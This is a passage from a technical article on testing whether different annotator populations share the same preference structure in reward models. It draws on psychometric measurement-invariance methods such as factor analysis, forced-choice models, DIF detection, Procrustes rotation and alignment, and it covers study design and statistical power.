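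Two populations may need different reward directions. Suppose annotators in population A differ only in how much warmth they want. In population B, people see warmth and information as two ways of being looked after, so anyone who wants more of one wants equally more of the other. The single factor in A has loadings of 2, 0 and 1 on the three comparisons. In B, the loadings are 2 − 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 0 = 1. Rescaling the factor cannot turn one list into the other, so metric invariance fails for this one-factor model. The difference would also be visible in the choices, because a preference for the full rules over the vague summary is unrelated to an annotator's other choices in A but correlates positively with them in B.

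The two populations can have different numbers in V without such a failure. Eldagla and colleagues point out that multiplying V by any invertible matrix, and the weights by its inverse, leaves every prediction unchanged. The populations share their factors if their directions span the same space, even if no single direction matches.

The hypothesis that two populations share V must therefore specify the number of directions, K. If the directions V_A fit population A and V_B fit population B, a model containing both sets fits both populations, because annotators can have zero weight on the other population's directions. In the example, two shared directions would fit both countries, even though people within each country differ along only one line. Sharing V restricts the model only if researchers limit K to the number of directions that each population needs on its own.

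An intercept can also shift on a single comparison. Suppose the vague summary contains a phrase that sounds official and trustworthy in B's language, and the log-odds for the full rules are 1 in B instead of 2. The log-odds would fall by the same amount if people in B cared less about information, with an average weight on it 0.5 lower. But the comforting response would then gain 0.5 in log-odds against the benefit rules, because it is less informative than they are. If that gain is absent, a difference in what people want cannot explain the change.

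With K factors, differences in factor means can produce only shifts that are linear combinations of the K columns of loadings. If 200 comparisons measure eight factors, eight differences in means must account for 200 shifts, leaving 192 testable restrictions.

Researchers still need an assumption to say which comparisons have shifted, but Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that they can detect some shifts without one. If two comparisons have equal loadings, the gap between their intercepts does not depend on where the factor's zero point lies. If that gap differs between populations, at least one of the two comparisons has shifted, but researchers cannot tell which from the gap alone.

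One option is to choose the factor difference that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. In Wallin and Huang's example, the true shifts on five equally weighted questions are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The rule treats the median shift as no shift, and since the true median is zero, it recovers the true values. It would fail if most of the questions had shifted in the same direction.

### What cancels and what stays in the intercepts

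If people in B gave every response 3 more points of reward than people in A, perhaps because they are more enthusiastic about AI, the Bradley–Terry model would predict the same choices for both groups, because it depends only on differences in reward between responses. A bonus shared by all responses to one prompt also cancels. Psychologists use forced-choice questionnaires, in which people choose between statements instead of rating each one, partly for this reason. As Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) explain in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, a person who tends to agree with everything cannot do so on such a questionnaire.

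A shift does not cancel when it affects only one response or the comparison itself. The official-sounding phrase in the vague summary affects only that response's reward, so it changes the difference in reward between the two. A habit of choosing whichever response appears first also remains, because it adds directly to the log-odds rather than to either response's reward.

Because of the same cancellation, researchers cannot tell from choices whether people in B are more satisfied with AI responses overall. They also cannot distinguish weak preferences from erratic choices, because two-option answers do not reveal the residual variance. Doubling the residual standard deviation in B would halve the fitted weights there.

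*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model in which every reward has a mean and a standard deviation. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The paper addresses this by adding information about single responses, the probability that each one exceeds two fixed levels of utility.

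Factor analysis does not find a preference that everyone shares, even though that preference affects choices. In the example, annotators in A differ in how much warmth they want but all give information the same weight. Each therefore has log-odds of 2 for the full rules over the vague summary and chooses the full rules about 88% of the time. The remaining variation in this choice is chance, so it is unrelated to their other choices. The preference for information, the strongest in the data, therefore affects only the intercept and produces no factor. This could limit the annotator design in practice, since Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain in prediction from individual deviations in two real datasets.

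The consequences are greater when people agree within each population but the two populations disagree. Suppose everyone in country A prefers the formal word for "you" to the same degree, and everyone in country B prefers the informal one to the same degree. A factor analysis within either country finds no factor for formality. The intercepts of all comparisons that involve forms of address differ between the countries, so scalar invariance fails, although people in both countries may understand the question in the same way. A low-rank model fitted to the pooled data could give formality its own direction, along which people differ only between countries. The fourth factor in Meredith's combined sample, which represented sex differences, arose in a similar way.

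### The same model in forced-choice questionnaires

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares built their model on a proposal that the psychologist Louis Thurstone made in 1927. Each statement evokes an unobserved utility in a person, and the person chooses the statement with the higher utility. For person i and statement a, the utility depends on the traits η that the questionnaire measures:

t_ia = μ_a + λ_a · η_i + ε_ia

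A choice between statements a and b then depends on

t_ia − t_ib = (μ_a − μ_b) + (λ_a − λ_b) · η_i + (ε_ia − ε_ib)

Replacing the statements with responses gives the annotator design, apart from some details. A response's mean utility is φ · V w̄, its loadings are Vᵀφ, and subtracting one response from the other produces Δ_j. Thurstone's errors are normal rather than logistic, and each statement in Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's questionnaires measures only one trait, whereas a response can load on every reward direction. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also estimate the loadings from people's choices, while LoRe computes them from the embedding.

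If two responses are equally warm, their loadings on warmth cancel in the formula, so the choice between them can't be used to infer how much warmth the annotator wants.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares estimate the intercept of each pair freely, without requiring it to equal the difference between the two mean utilities. LoRe is much stricter, because the K numbers in w̄ determine the intercepts of all comparisons. Free intercepts are better for testing invariance. If the embedding misses something that affects average choices equally in both countries, they can absorb it, and it will not count as a difference between the countries.

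Pairs are also the least informative format for studying residuals. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares show that when a questionnaire uses pairs to measure more than two traits, the residual variances of the statements cannot be estimated and have to be fixed by convention. Preference data often consist of pairs, so a full test of strict invariance would need another kind of judgment.

People who judge pairs one at a time can contradict themselves, preferring the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, explain that such data, unlike rankings, need an additional error term for each comparison. Choices that involve the same response also share its residual ε, so they can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the factors. Jansen and Schulze conclude that the common practice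 of grouping statements into blocks gives biased results, so these models are not settled even in psychology.

The reward-model literature can borrow the tests for differential item functioning (DIF) described in *Detecting DIF in Forced-Choice Assessments*. A group difference in a statement's mean utility μ makes the statement more or less attractive to one group at every level of the trait. A difference in its loading λ makes the gap between groups vary with the trait level. Because people judge the statements in a block together, researchers test the whole block. They set one mean utility per block to zero and estimate the others relative to it. A block of two responses therefore has only one difference in mean utility to test, and researchers cannot attribute a shift to either response unless that response also appears in other comparisons.

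To test whether a block works the same way in two groups, researchers can assume that a few anchor blocks do and let the others differ, or they can hold all blocks equal except the one they are testing. *Detecting DIF in Multidimensional Forced Choice Measures* (Stark, Joo and Lee, 2020) examined both methods in simulations. With correctly chosen anchors, the first method identified more than 95% of the blocks that worked differently in most conditions. Holding all other blocks equal worked far less well.

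Plantz (2024), in *Advancing Validity Evidence and Methodology for Forced-Choice Assessment*, then simulated the more realistic case in which some anchors are faulty. The methods no longer accurately identified which blocks worked differently. They would have this problem from the start with preference data, because developers do not write comparisons to serve as anchors.

LoRe's weights also share a problem with traditional forced-choice scores. Those scores have the same total for every person, so nobody can be above average on all traits. Psychologists call such scores ipsative and consider it problematic to compare people using them. LoRe similarly requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. If people in B have a higher average weight on warmth, they must have a lower one on something else, whether or not they care less about it. The fixed sum also means that K directions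 yield at most K − 1 factors. Eldagla and colleagues instead let weights take any value, including negative ones.

### Ratings of responses

In the response design, annotators in each country rate the same responses, for example 500 of them, on several qualities. Luo and colleagues mention datasets with ratings of relevance, correctness, completeness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Each response is a unit, and the rating on each quality is an indicator. The factors are broader qualities that people perceive in responses, such as warmth or informativeness.

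Invariance here means that people in A and B give the same ratings to responses they perceive the same way. Testing for it is the most direct way to find out what "helpful" means to each group. If the "helpful" rating loads mainly on warmth in A and on informativeness in B, the word means different things in the two countries. The annotator design can detect that people's choices are organised differently, but it does not provide a label for the difference.

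The response design cannot show what people want, because an annotator may recognise that a response is warm and still dislike it. Averaging the ratings within each country also hides disagreements among annotators there, who may interpret "helpful" in two different ways.

Rating habits don't cancel out in separate ratings as they do in a comparison. If people in population B use the upper end of every scale, this habit can look like a higher factor mean. Because both populations rate the same responses, higher ratings in B cannot come from better responses, a check that ordinary questionnaires lack. They could still come from a more favourable perception of those responses. Using the same responses also makes the two sets of ratings dependent, like the answers of parents and their own children, and the model has to allow for this.

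Luo and colleagues note that detailed human ratings are expensive and that ratings generated by a language model can introduce biases. A more basic problem for a test of invariance is that generated ratings do not come from the populations researchers want to compare.

### One reward head for each population

The simplest design fits a separate reward head to each population's choices and compares the resulting vectors, usually by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Bose and colleagues mention earlier work that trained separate reward models for categories of users, and they object that people's preferences may not follow the categories. The design doesn't require annotator identities, and the populations don't have to judge the same comparisons. But if they judged different prompts, the prompts themselves may account for a difference between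 the heads.

Similar heads mean that the populations have similar average preferences, which is a different property from measurement invariance. In the three-comparison example, the average weights on warmth and information are 0.5 and 1 in A, and both are 1 in B. If the two directions are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between the heads is 0.95. Invariance holds perfectly, and the heads differ only because people in B want more warmth. Conversely, two populations with the same average weights have the same head even if metric invariance fails because their wishes vary along different dimensions.

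The cosine can mislead even as a measure of average preferences. Eldagla and colleagues compared their fitted population direction with the original reward head and found cosines of only 0.01 and 0.05 on two datasets, although the scores from the two vectors correlated at 0.63 and 0.75. This can happen when responses differ much more along some directions than others. Suppose the standard deviation of embedding differences is ten times as large along one direction as along any other. Two heads of length 1 that each have a component of 0.3 in that direction, and whose remaining components are orthogonal, have a cosine of 0.09, but their scores correlate at 0.91. Researchers should therefore also compare the heads' predictions on the same response pairs.

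### One embedding for every population

The low-rank version of the annotator design and the method of comparing reward heads by their cosine both use one frozen embedding for everyone, so the embedding difference Δ_j is the same for A and B. This assumes that each comparison presents people in both countries with the same contrast, and that they can differ only in how much weight they give to each part of it.

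Suppose two responses differ in a form of politeness that people in B notice at once but the embedding barely captures. The corresponding part of Δ_j is close to zero, so under any V of ordinary size the comparison has almost no loading on politeness in either country. The loadings look equal even though the choices of people in B depend on a difference that the model treats as noise. Similarly, two comparisons with nearly the same Δ get nearly the same loadings, even if people in B see them as quite different.

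Bose and colleagues, like Eldagla and colleagues, took their embedding from a reward model already trained on preference data. Such an embedding may separate responses best along the qualities that mattered to the people who supplied those data. Populations might then appear to share a structure partly because the earlier training did not capture the qualities on which they differ.

Researchers can reduce this problem by first estimating the intercept and loadings of each comparison in each country from the choices alone. They can then check how much of these estimates the reward directions reproduce. If the choices in B show a factor that no direction in the embedding reproduces, the reward model lacks a dimension that people there use to judge responses. Training a separate embedding for each population would also avoid assuming a common contrast, but the entries of the two embeddings would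 no longer correspond, so researchers could not compare the vectors directly.

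## How the test is run on reward model embeddings

There is no published example to copy, so researchers would have to combine routine steps from psychometrics with methods from personalised reward modelling. The procedure below follows the annotator design, in which the units are people and the indicators are their choices.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
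| 1. Fix one embedding | A reward model and the texts | One embedding difference Δ per comparison | The embedding misses a quality that matters to one population |
| 2. Choose comparisons that every population judges | Prompts with two responses each | A table of choices with a row per annotator | The populations see different prompts |
| 3. Reduce the embedding | Δ for every comparison | A few directions and indicators for each | The directions reflect the prompts or one population |
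| 4. Explore the factors in each population | The choices of half the annotators | The number of factors and their loadings | Rotation makes equal structures look different |
| 5. Fit the confirmatory model | The choices of the other half | Loadings and intercepts for each population | The pattern fits only one population |
| 6. Impose the levels in turn | The fitted model | The highest level that holds | The fit criteria disagree |
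| 7. Locate the offending comparisons | Estimates for each comparison | A list of shifted comparisons | Most comparisons shift the same way |
| 8. Refit with those left free | The list from step 7 | Factor differences on a common scale | Too few anchors remain |

### Preparing the embedding and the comparisons

Researchers run every prompt and response through one frozen model and store the embeddings. Mistakes in this step are easy to miss. Besides the formatting error in the LoRe code, Eldagla and colleagues found that the code loaded the reward model without its reward head and used a column from an internal layer instead. The code also embedded an empty pair of brackets for the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response. Multiplying a few stored embeddings by the supposed reward head and comparing the results with the reward model's published scores would have revealed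 the wrong head.

The embedding also has to contain the qualities people judge by. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on each frozen reward model's embeddings to recognise six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and complexity. The classifier told harmful from harmless responses with 90.9% accuracy in one model based on Llama 3.1, but with only 54.5% accuracy in both UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B. The identical low scores suggest that the classifier gave the more common label every time. If populations disagreed about harmlessness, the disagreement would probably look like noise in a test built on either of those two embeddings. High scores can have the same cause (five models score exactly 90.9% on complexity), so researchers should compare each score with the accuracy they would get by always guessing the more common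 label.

An embedding from a reward model may favour the qualities that mattered to earlier annotators. Luo and colleagues also tried the embedding of Gemma-2-9B-it, a general assistant model without a reward head. With it, their method predicted preferences on five named qualities with 80% accuracy, compared with 90% and 93% for two reward models. The general model can therefore be used to check for this bias, although assistant models have often had some preference training too.

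Every population has to judge the same comparisons, but each annotator can judge a random subset of them. International school tests use this design. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 277,138 students from 37 countries in the 2022 round of PISA. Each student answered only some of the 169 questions. Because the questions were assigned at random, the missing answers do not bias the estimates. Missing judgments would bias them if annotators picked their own prompts.

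### From 4,096 coordinates to a few indicators

The most direct plan would treat the embedding's coordinates as indicators. For each annotator, researchers could subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen response's in every comparison and average the differences, which gives 4,096 numbers per person. A factor model of those numbers has to reproduce 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct variances and covariances. With 1,000 annotators, the observed covariance matrix has a rank of at most 999, so at least 3,097 directions would have no variance. The standard estimators would fail because they need to invert the matrix.

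A workable test uses a few directions and several indicators for each. An indicator can be one comparison whose responses differ mainly along the direction, or a set of such comparisons, scored by how often the annotator chose the response that lies higher on the direction. For example, a test with four directions, three sets per direction and five comparisons per set needs 60 comparisons and gives 12 indicators, which have 78 variances and covariances.

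Sets of choices help because single choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. If each choice were an independent draw, the probability of choosing the favoured response would be about 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The majority of five such choices would then favour that response about 94% of the time.

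The sets must not share comparisons. If a choice between comforting words and the benefit rules counted toward both scores, picking the comforting words would raise an annotator's warmth score and lower their information score, so chance variation in that choice would create a negative correlation between the two. Grouping comparisons into sets can also hide a shift in one comparison, or two shifts that cancel, so researchers have to examine single comparisons to find the source of a failure.

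#### Principal components

Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for taking directions from principal component analysis. They write z for the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and centre the data so that z averages zero. A reward head w trained with a penalty λ on its length maximises

average log σ(w · z) − λ‖w‖²

The gradient of this expression is the average of (1 − σ(w · z)) z, minus 2λw. When w · z is small, 1 − σ(w · z) is approximately ½ + c(w · z) for some constant c. The ½ drops out because z averages zero. With Σ for the average of zzᵀ, the gradient is zero when

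Σw = (2λ / c) w

This equation defines principal components, and Luo and colleagues conclude that these are approximately connected to the learned preference direction.

The constant, however, is −1/4, which turns the equation into Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. Centring has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is the very thing a reward head learns from. If m is that average and the data are left uncentred, the same approximation gives

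w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹ m

where I is the identity matrix. This depends on m and is not in general a principal component.

The components may still be useful directions. With five labelled examples per quality to set the weights, 100 components of a small Gemma reward model reached 90.0% accuracy on the five qualities. A single trained head reached 71.4%. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to combine.

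Computing components separately for each population and then comparing them has a more serious problem. Reversing a choice changes z to −z, but (−z)(−z)ᵀ equals zzᵀ, so if two populations judge the same comparisons, Σ is identical for both whatever they choose. The components would match perfectly even if everyone in B preferred the opposite of everyone in A.

Computing the components on different prompts causes the opposite error. *Globally aligned Principal Component Analysis for multi-group data* (Fathi, Cremona and Severino, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example with two groups of 200 observations. The direction of greatest variation is at 30° in one group and −35° in the other. With the means and covariances chosen for the example, the pooled direction is at about 21°, close to the first group's direction and 56° from the second's. The line between the two group means is at 23°, nearly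 the same angle, so the pooled component mostly describes the difference between the groups. If the groups differ in size, the larger one also dominates the pooled components. Researchers should therefore compute one set of components from the shared comparisons.

#### Named concepts and sparse features

A direction can instead be built from a concept chosen in advance. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed only in one concept, such as confidence or formatting, and took the difference between the average embeddings of the two sides. The resulting factor would be easy to interpret, but the directions overlapped heavily. Their eleven concepts gave only about 3.5 independent directions by one measure, and the cosine between "safety" and "values" was 0.98.

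The directions also depended on which model wrote the text. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical instructions for each of six concepts, and the cosines between the resulting directions averaged 0.67. For "repetition" the cosine was −0.25, although the text from both models looked correct. Sampling error cannot explain this, because directions estimated from separate halves of one model's text had cosines of at least 0.85. They recommend averaging over several models, which would reduce the problem.

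Human ratings are another source of named directions. Huo and colleagues trained classifiers for "helpful" on an existing set of ratings, so the classifiers reflect how those raters understood the word. Using them to test whether populations understand the word the same way would favour one answer.

Sparse autoencoders, which other researchers have applied to feedback datasets, rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Eldagla and colleagues used one with 16,384 entries, 256 of them active at a time, which gives four times as many candidates as there were coordinates. Researchers would have to select a few entries on separate data, because the best of 16,384 will look good by chance. An entry that is active in only a handful of comparisons also can't supply several indicators.

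Principal components of the shared comparisons seem the safest starting point, because they require no labels from any population. But they rank directions by how much responses vary, and a quality that people care about may vary little. Named concepts can then help interpret the resulting factors.

### Matching factors between populations

Researchers next explore how the choices vary together within each population, using half of its annotators. For two-option answers, they use tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the unobserved continuous responses behind two choices are related. The analysis suggests how many factors each population needs and gives every comparison a loading on each factor.

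The numbering of these factors is arbitrary, because replacing V with VR, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the predictions unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can even give a column any cosine with a named concept. Column 1 in A may therefore correspond to column 3 in B, or to a mixture of several columns. For example, in *Psychometric Properties of the Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory–III*, a comparison of clinical questionnaires, the first factor in the Arabic-speaking sample resembled the third factor of an American study (0.90) more than the first (0.86).

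Those figures are Tucker's congruence coefficients. If a_j and b_j are the loadings of comparison j on a factor in A and in B, the coefficient is

φ = Σ a_j b_j / √( Σ a_j² · Σ b_j² )

The congruence coefficient works like a cosine and equals 1 when the two lists of loadings are proportional. Before computing it, researchers align the loading matrices L_A and L_B using Procrustes rotation, which finds the rotation R that minimises the sum of squared entries of L_A − L_B R. The singular value decomposition L_Bᵀ L_A = P D Qᵀ gives R = P Qᵀ.

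Suppose that four comparisons measure warmth and information, and that the software happens to return B's solution turned by 45°:

| Comparison | Loadings in A | Loadings in B, as computed | Loadings in B, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0 | 0.57, −0.57 | 0.8, 0 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0 | 0.42, −0.42 | 0.6, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.8 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0, 0.8 |
| 4 | 0, 0.6 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0, 0.6 |

Before rotation, the first factors have a congruence of 0.71. They would count as dissimilar under the convention in *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, an article on comparing factors between samples of apes, where 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity and 0.95 or more indicates equality. After rotation, the congruence is 1, because the two populations have the same structure.

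In the reward model, researchers should rotate the loadings on the shared comparisons rather than the columns of V, because nearly perpendicular vectors can still rank responses similarly.

Opinions differ on how much a high congruence proves. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* treats the method as a test of metric invariance. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, call it the least rigorous of the methods they teach, because it measures only the overall similarity of loadings. It can therefore miss a difference in a single comparison. If 20 comparisons all have a loading of 0.7 in A, and in B 19 of them still load 0.7 but one loads 0, φ is still 0.97. Rotation also capitalises on chance when there are few comparisons and many factors. Congruence is best used to match the factors in A and B before the confirmatory test.

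### Fitting the model and imposing the levels

The annotators set aside earlier provide fresh data. They judge the same comparisons, because loadings belong to comparisons and the test is whether the pattern holds for new people. Whether the embedding can predict the loadings of new comparisons is a separate question that requires new prompts. Eldagla and colleagues kept whole prompts out of training in their artificial data because a model can otherwise memorise which response wins.

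For annotator i and comparison j, the model of the choice is

log-odds_ij = τ_j + λ_j · η_i + γ_j (if i belongs to population B)

The extra term γ_j is the shift of comparison j in population B. Two annotators with the same underlying preferences but from different populations have odds that differ by a factor of exp(γ_j), so a shift of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65. At the metric level, researchers also check whether λ_j differs between populations.

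Because η is unobserved, full maximum likelihood averages over all its possible values. Software often does this on a grid, which for eight factors with 15 points each has 15⁸, or about 2.6 billion, combinations. With more than a few factors, researchers usually fit the tetrachoric correlations instead, or replace the grid with random sampling. Either way, they have to fix the residual variances, so more erratic answers to a comparison in B will look like a smaller loading and an intercept closer to zero.

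Choices by the same person are not independent, so the number of annotators matters more than the number of choices. Suppose 200 annotators make 50 choices each, and two choices by the same person correlate at 0.05. The 10,000 choices then contain about as much information on the population average as 10,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 2,900 independent choices. A factor model with annotators as units accounts for this, but a regression with one row per choice does so only if researchers correct its standard errors. If someone judges the same comparison twice, the model must also allow the residuals of the two answers to correlate, because anything peculiar to that comparison affects both.

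The levels can give an ambiguous result even with good data. In *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis*, Van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues (2013) tested four questions about willingness to carry out a new payment policy on 570 Dutch psychologists and 504 psychiatrists. CFI was 0.992 for the configural model, 0.990 with equal loadings and 0.980 with equal intercepts as well. The last drop, 0.010, just passes the usual convention, and RMSEA rose by only 0.008, but the χ² test rejected equal intercepts (p = 0.003). A researcher who had not chosen the criterion in advance could have reported either outcome.

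### When there is only one label

Some datasets contain only one overall rating for each response. In the response design, that leaves one indicator, but a factor model needs several. Padgett (2026) explains why one is too few in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*. One question gives two quantities per group, the location and the spread of the answers, but the model has four that could differ between groups: the loading, the factor mean, the factor variance and the residual variance.

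Padgett's method penalises differences between groups, so it treats a group as different from the rest only if there is strong evidence for this in the data. Applied to a survey question on happiness, it singled out Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey across a wide range of penalties. But the method cannot show whether Indonesians are happier or tend to give higher answers to such questions, and Padgett warns against using it in place of tests with several questions.

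Asking only for an overall judgment is less of a problem in the annotator design. Researchers can keep asking "Which response is better?" as long as each annotator answers it for many comparisons that involve trade-offs between different qualities. If each annotator judges only one comparison, researchers again have only one indicator per person.

### Locating the shifted comparisons

When a level fails, researchers look for the comparisons responsible, usually without knowing in advance which ones are safe anchors. In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) develop a statistical test for one factor that is based on minimising the sum of the absolute shifts.

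Chen and colleagues' procedure first fits the model with an arbitrary comparison as the anchor. It then finds the change c in B's factor mean that minimises Σ|γ_j − λ_j c|, and subtracts λ_j c from each estimated shift. The choice of temporary anchor does not affect the result. To obtain p-values, the software draws thousands of random errors of the size expected in the estimates and repeats the minimisation for each draw. Methods that select anchors step by step, or that shrink small shifts to zero, do not give valid p-values, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify large shifts just as well.

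The rule works only if enough comparisons have no shift. When all loadings are equal, more than half is enough. If the largest loading is ρ times the smallest, the guarantee requires a share of more than ρ / (1 + ρ), which is two thirds for ρ = 2 and 80% for ρ = 4. Smaller shares can be enough when positive and negative shifts balance. Loadings taken from an embedding may vary widely, so it helps to choose comparisons whose responses differ by similar amounts. With several factors, c becomes a list of numbers and the minimisation still works, but the guarantee for one factor does not automatically carry over.

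At the 5% level, testing 200 comparisons with no real difference would produce about ten false alarms. Chen and colleagues suggest the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged comparisons.

The embedding helps interpret the flagged comparisons. If they have nothing in common, each may have its own cause, such as an ambiguous phrase. If their Δ vectors all have a large component along one direction that the factors don't cover, the populations probably treat another quality differently. Freeing twenty intercepts would then hide the need for another factor.

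In the last step, researchers free the flagged parameters and estimate the factor differences again, preferably with annotators whose data were not used in the search. Otherwise the same chance variation that led them to free a comparison also affects the final estimate. Fischer and Karl add that researchers can stop here, and are perfectly justified in concluding that two groups should not be compared.

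### Many populations at once

Testing populations in pairs becomes unmanageable when there are dozens of them. Alignment optimisation starts from the configural model, in which each population has its own loadings and intercepts, then searches for the factor means and variances that make these as similar as possible. The penalty for a difference grows roughly with its square root. One difference of 1 adds 1 to the total penalty, while four differences of 0.25 add 0.5 each, or 2 in total, so minimising the penalty favours solutions with a few large differences and many tiny ones.

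When Cintron and colleagues used alignment on their 16 groups, 24% of the loadings and 5% of the intercepts differed in some group. They accepted the comparison because simulations suggest that results are trustworthy when less than about 25% differ. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which turned to alignment after scalar invariance had failed across many countries, also requires differences in factor means and variances to explain over 90% of the variation between groups in the loadings and intercepts. Cintron and colleagues' results would have failed this requirement, because the share was between 61% and 85% for their eight intercepts.

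Unequal group sizes also affected which differences the test could detect. The groups ranged from 209 to 4,195 people, and every flagged intercept belonged to a group of at least 2,679. The small groups may have had the same differences but too few people for the test to detect them.

Bayesian approximate invariance is suited to cases where nearly everything differs slightly between groups. Researchers assume beforehand that these differences are close to zero, for example normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes a difference above 0.2 unlikely but not impossible. In simulations by van de Schoot and colleagues, this method recovered the true gap between groups better than full or partial invariance when there were many small differences. Partial invariance is still the better fit when there are one or two large ones. *Approximate Measurement Invariance of Willingness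 to Sacrifice for the Environment*, a comparison of 30 countries, describes combining the Bayesian method with alignment and stresses how much the results depend on the assumed standard deviation, so researchers should report results for several values.

Ouyang and colleagues extend the minimum-sum rule to the whole table of questions and countries. Their method needs neither a reference country nor a question that works the same way everywhere. It only needs enough zero shifts in each row and column, a weaker condition than alignment requires when alignment also uses absolute differences. The choice of method can change a country's rank. In reading, Finland ranked 22nd of 37 by their method and 14th by the residual-based method that PISA normally uses.

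They also measured how similar the countries' shifts were. The Nordic countries were close to one another, as were Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, while Japan and Korea were far from most others. Researchers could group annotator populations by the same kind of distance, then run the ordinary test within each cluster. They would need new annotators for that test, because populations grouped for their similarity will look invariant in the data used to group them.

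### Controls and statistical power

Shuffling the group labels shows how much CFI drops by chance when the populations don't differ. Researchers assign annotators to populations at random, keeping each person's choices together, and repeat the analysis perhaps 1,000 times. They use the drop that only 5% of the shuffled datasets exceed as the cut-off. This cut-off is based on the data being tested, so researchers don't have to rely on 0.010, which comes from simulations of questionnaires. Shuffling also removes real differences in values between the populations, so the cut-off is approximate when such differences exist.

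To find out what the procedure would miss, researchers can plant a difference in a shuffled dataset. They take a comparison that splits annotators evenly and, in one group, switch about a quarter of the choices for the second response to the first. This raises that group's share choosing the first response from 50% to 62%, a shift of 0.5 in log-odds. They then count how often the search finds the planted difference. Eldagla and colleagues similarly planted preferences in real embeddings to check that their method could recover individual differences.

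With 200 annotators in each population, the standard error of a difference in log-odds is roughly 0.20, and a test of one comparison at the 5% level would detect the planted shift about 69% of the time. If researchers test 200 comparisons and divide the 5% among them, the chance of detecting that shift falls to about 12%, so a study of this size that finds no shifted comparisons provides very little evidence that there are none. With 1,000 annotators per population and the same 200 comparisons, the chance rises to about 97%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat the factor difference as known.

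Translated duplicates help separate the effects of wording and population. Bilingual annotators judge some comparisons in both languages, far enough apart in time that they don't just repeat their first answers. If their judgments shift between versions, translation is a likely cause. If their judgments agree but the populations still differ, the cause is probably something else, although bilingual people may not be typical of either population. Researchers should also embed both versions. If the two Δ vectors differ markedly, the embedding depends on language, and the two populations are already treated differently at step 1.

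Finally, researchers repeat the analysis with a second embedding model, because a shift that appears with only one may come from how that model represents the responses rather than from the annotators. They can check whether the same comparisons are flagged and whether the estimated factor differences are similar, but they can't match components by number. In the work of Luo and colleagues, component 9 best predicted preferences about humour in one reward model, while components 7 and 37 tied in the other. Refitting one model with new random starting values is a much weaker check. In the work of Eldagla and colleagues, the population direction was almost unchanged across ten random starts (cosine 0.9999), but the cosine fell to 0.86 when they trained on different data.

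## Which comparisons and annotators the test needs

Two populations can pass every step of the test only because the responses they compared were too alike to reveal a difference. Another common problem is that the populations judged different material, so their answers cannot be compared. Most existing preference data have at least one of these problems.

### Responses that differ along the factor

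In the annotator design, a choice between two equally warm responses gives no information about how much warmth an annotator wants, and a comparison with a small loading on warmth gives little. Suppose annotators' wishes for warmth have a standard deviation of 1. If two comparisons both have loadings of 1, the continuous responses behind the choices correlate at 1 / (1 + 3.29) ≈ 0.23, where 3.29 is the variance of the logistic residual. If both loadings are 0.2, the correlation is 0.04 / 3.33 ≈ 0.01. With 1,000 annotators, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.05, so the factor would be very hard to detect.

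Populations can appear to agree when the comparisons fail to detect a factor on which they differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, the choices don't show this disagreement. Two populations that differ sharply over religion could then have equal loadings and intercepts on every comparison. Scalar invariance would hold for those comparisons, but this would not show that it holds for comparisons that involve faith.

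Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models produce such contrasts on their own. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values. For each everyday prompt, such as a request for productivity tips, they sampled four responses independently from a model and had GPT-4o judge which values the responses reflected. Averaged over the models, only 15% of the sets of four responses contained one that reflected traditional values, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values.

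Drawing more independent responses is an inefficient remedy. If four draws include a traditional response 15% of the time, each draw has about a 4% chance of producing one, and it would take about 23 draws to have a 60% chance of getting at least one. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes similar ones less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

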